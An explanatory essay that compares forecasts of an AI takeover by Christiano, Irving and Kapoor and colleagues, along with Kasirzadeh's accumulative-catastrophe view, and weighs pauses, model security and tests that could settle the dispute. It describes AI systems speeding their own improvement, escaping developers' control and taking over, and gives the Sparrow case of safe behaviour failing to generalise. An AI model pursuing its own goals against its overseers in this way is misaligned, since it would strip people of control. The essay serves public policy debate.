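Waiting is much more dangerous if the hazard could end people's ability to respond. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

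Christiano gave more precise figures in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he did as a private citizen. He put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that, without a slowdown, he sees at least a 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover.

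Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). A steady 10% a year would give only 27% over the same period. The two estimates can't be treated as points on the same risk curve, however, because only the 50% assumes that companies fail to take those steps. Headlines that omit this condition present a warning about companies' choices as an unconditional prediction.

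Christiano argues that AI systems that are good at AI research could speed up their own improvement until they are far more capable than people, and that developers would probably lose control of them at some point in that process. Developers might notice and want to stop, but by then their models would be extremely valuable, and the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft. If one company paused, a rival could run a stolen copy of its model without pausing. Christiano also doubts that today's risk assessments are good enough to show when things are going wrong.

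He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Asked about the companies' current work on algorithms, he said "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This condition for ending the pause is useful because outsiders could at least partly check it by having skilled teams try to steal a model.

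The probabilities are one informed person's judgment, and nobody has a record of past takeovers to test them against. The argument about theft is easier to assess and doesn't depend on the exact date. If a slowdown might ever be necessary, companies need good security before it begins.

### Irving: the evidence may come too late

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is less certain about the date but just as opposed to waiting. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, and thinks actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The figure, which he says is imprecise, reflects several basic disputes that he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course.

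In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded in June for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that all the evidence about how well safety methods work comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways. He expects the situation to change once models surpass the people supervising them, and no current experiment covers that case. Developers can try again if they fail to build a more capable model, but they may not be able to if they fail badly enough at keeping a superintelligence under control.

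Irving illustrated the problem with Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without producing racist text. When they later trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The example shows that good behaviour in one setting can fail to carry over to another, but it provides little evidence of how likely this is in a superintelligence. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better.

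Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years but readily accepts that it could take 10 to 20. He wants governments to slow development now in either case, partly because he thinks a pause would sacrifice little. In his view, people have barely learned how to use existing models, so the economy could keep gaining from them for years even if all new training stopped. When Reed asked why these gains didn't yet show up in growth statistics, Irving cited mostly his own and other users' experience. He also acknowledged a real trade-off, since stronger models would do more things better.

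It is harder to decide when such a pause should end. If the decisive evidence exists only after someone builds a superintelligence, a pause that waits for it could last forever. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is trying to avoid this problem with mathematical models and small experiments designed to imitate supervising something smarter than oneself. These might show that one family of methods fails while another works. It is far from clear whether such results would convince a government or an impatient company.

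### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: people and organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they disagree that better AI will remove every other obstacle. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think the pace of AI's effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's abilities.

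They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models to get early warning if this changes.

They mainly recommend making society more resilient, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a pause by a few companies would not remove the danger. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe.

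This position is strong on employment. Hospitals, banks and ministries take years to reorganise their work, and employment across the economy has changed little so far. It is weaker on takeover, because Christiano's scenario doesn't require ordinary companies to adopt AI. A takeover might follow soon after a laboratory first builds a sufficiently capable system.

Kapoor and colleagues could reply that an AI system would also face obstacles when it tried to act in the world. It would need factories, electricity and people's cooperation, and it would have to learn from real events that nobody can speed up at will. The two sides probably disagree most deeply about how much those obstacles would restrain a system far more capable than people.

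Slow adoption also helps Irving's case, because if organisations need years to absorb the AI they already have, society loses less by going without newer models for a while.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

All three positions treat a takeover as something that happens at a particular time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of catastrophe decisive, meaning an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the other type, an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

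Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and surveillance have destroyed trust in news and government. None of these harms threatens civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people riot, governments can't cooperate and regional conflicts grow into wars.

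The distinction changes which date counts as the hazard's arrival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can recover from a blackout of up to 30 days in 2026, that this limit falls by two days a year, and that attackers can cause a 14-day blackout. After 2034, one attack could ruin the country. If the attack comes in 2040, historians will probably date the catastrophe to that year, but the chance to prevent it with ordinary repairs was greatest before 2034. A forecast of the attack's date would not identify that earlier period.

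*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) connects job loss to loss of control by listing mass unemployment among the accumulative risks from AI. On this view, falling employment among young people could harm political stability as well as reduce their income. Current evidence is very far from showing mass unemployment, since most young Americans who can't get into exposed occupations seem to be working elsewhere.

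Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without human extinction by pointing out that the world is now far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. But the recovery from the pandemic suggests that modern societies can also absorb a very large shock. The scenario is a thought experiment, without probabilities for the individual steps or the whole chain.

Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the monitoring would need a lot of development, and compares it to the way financial regulators watch for danger across a whole banking system. But regulators failed to see the 2008 crisis coming in time, and monitoring of AI harms could fail in the same way.

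The two kinds of catastrophe call for different institutions. For the decisive kind, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, with emergency plans and international monitoring of advanced AI development, similar to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, she recommends that separate bodies monitor jobs, elections, power grids and other systems, and share what they find. A government that adopted only one of these approaches could miss a slow decline or respond too late to a takeover.

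### What each side would do now

The experts disagree less about policy than about dates. In the table, an asterisk marks a position inferred from the expert's wider argument.

| Measure | Christiano and Irving | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Halt or pause frontier development | Both want this now, Christiano specifically for work on algorithms | Oppose it as the main defence* |
| Protect models and research secrets from theft | Christiano's condition for resuming work | Useful, but no substitute for resilience* |
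| Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological misuse | Irving says any government can start alone | A central part of resilience* |
| Test whether AI can do open-ended research | Would address Irving's largest uncertainty* | Already doing so |
| Reform institutions so that they can adapt | Worthwhile but too slow for a three-year horizon* | Want this now |

Both sides can most easily agree on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. These work against human attackers and natural diseases as well as AI, so they are worth having whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or never. Both sides could also support better security at AI companies and independent tests of what the newest models can do, without agreeing on a date.

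The main remaining disagreement is over a pause, which Irving says could take two forms. A temporary pause, just before training a very dangerous model, would last a few months while companies moved staff to safety and perhaps accepted methods 2 to 10 times slower. A broader pause would need an international treaty. He thinks fewer than ten company and political leaders could substantially slow development if they agreed. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, goes further, calling for an outright ban without waiting for another warning.

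Option value favours the temporary pause, because people can restart training but might not be able to undo a takeover. A six-month pause could reduce the danger if people use it to secure models and test safety methods, but otherwise it would mostly postpone the danger.

### What would change their minds

Another year without an AI takeover would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of a takeover is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After one year without a takeover, the official should lower the probability of the 10% view from 50% to only about 47%. After three years, it would still be about 42%. It would take decades without a takeover to show that the pessimists were wrong.

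Tests of open-ended work could settle more, because both sides have called them important. Irving says the largest uncertainty in his forecast is whether models will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgment and long-term planning. He thinks people rely too much on this weakness, while Kapoor and colleagues see it as growing. Kapoor and colleagues would have reason to expect faster progress if reviewers began to accept AI agents' research papers regularly. If several more generations of models failed to reach that point while their scores on checkable tasks kept rising, Irving and Christiano would have reason to expect a longer wait.

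Other observations bear on how dangerous superintelligence would be once it arrived. Christiano could relax his demand if companies showed that expert attackers couldn't steal their models. Irving would be more reassured by a safety method that kept working when the supervisor was clearly weaker than the system it supervised. If such methods kept failing, even in small experiments, Kapoor and colleagues should become more willing to support a slowdown.

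For jobs, the most informative comparison would be between companies in the same industry that did and didn't adopt AI. If junior hiring fell only among the adopters, AI would be a much likelier cause. If the gap closed for everyone as hiring recovered, it would look more like the gaps after 2001 and 2008.

The two sides could agree that if expert reviewers accept agents' papers in two consecutive rounds of the research tests, governments will start a temporary pause they have already prepared. Christiano would probably object that this is too late, because he gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and because stolen models could make a pause useless. That is a good reason to begin the security work now, before the first test results.
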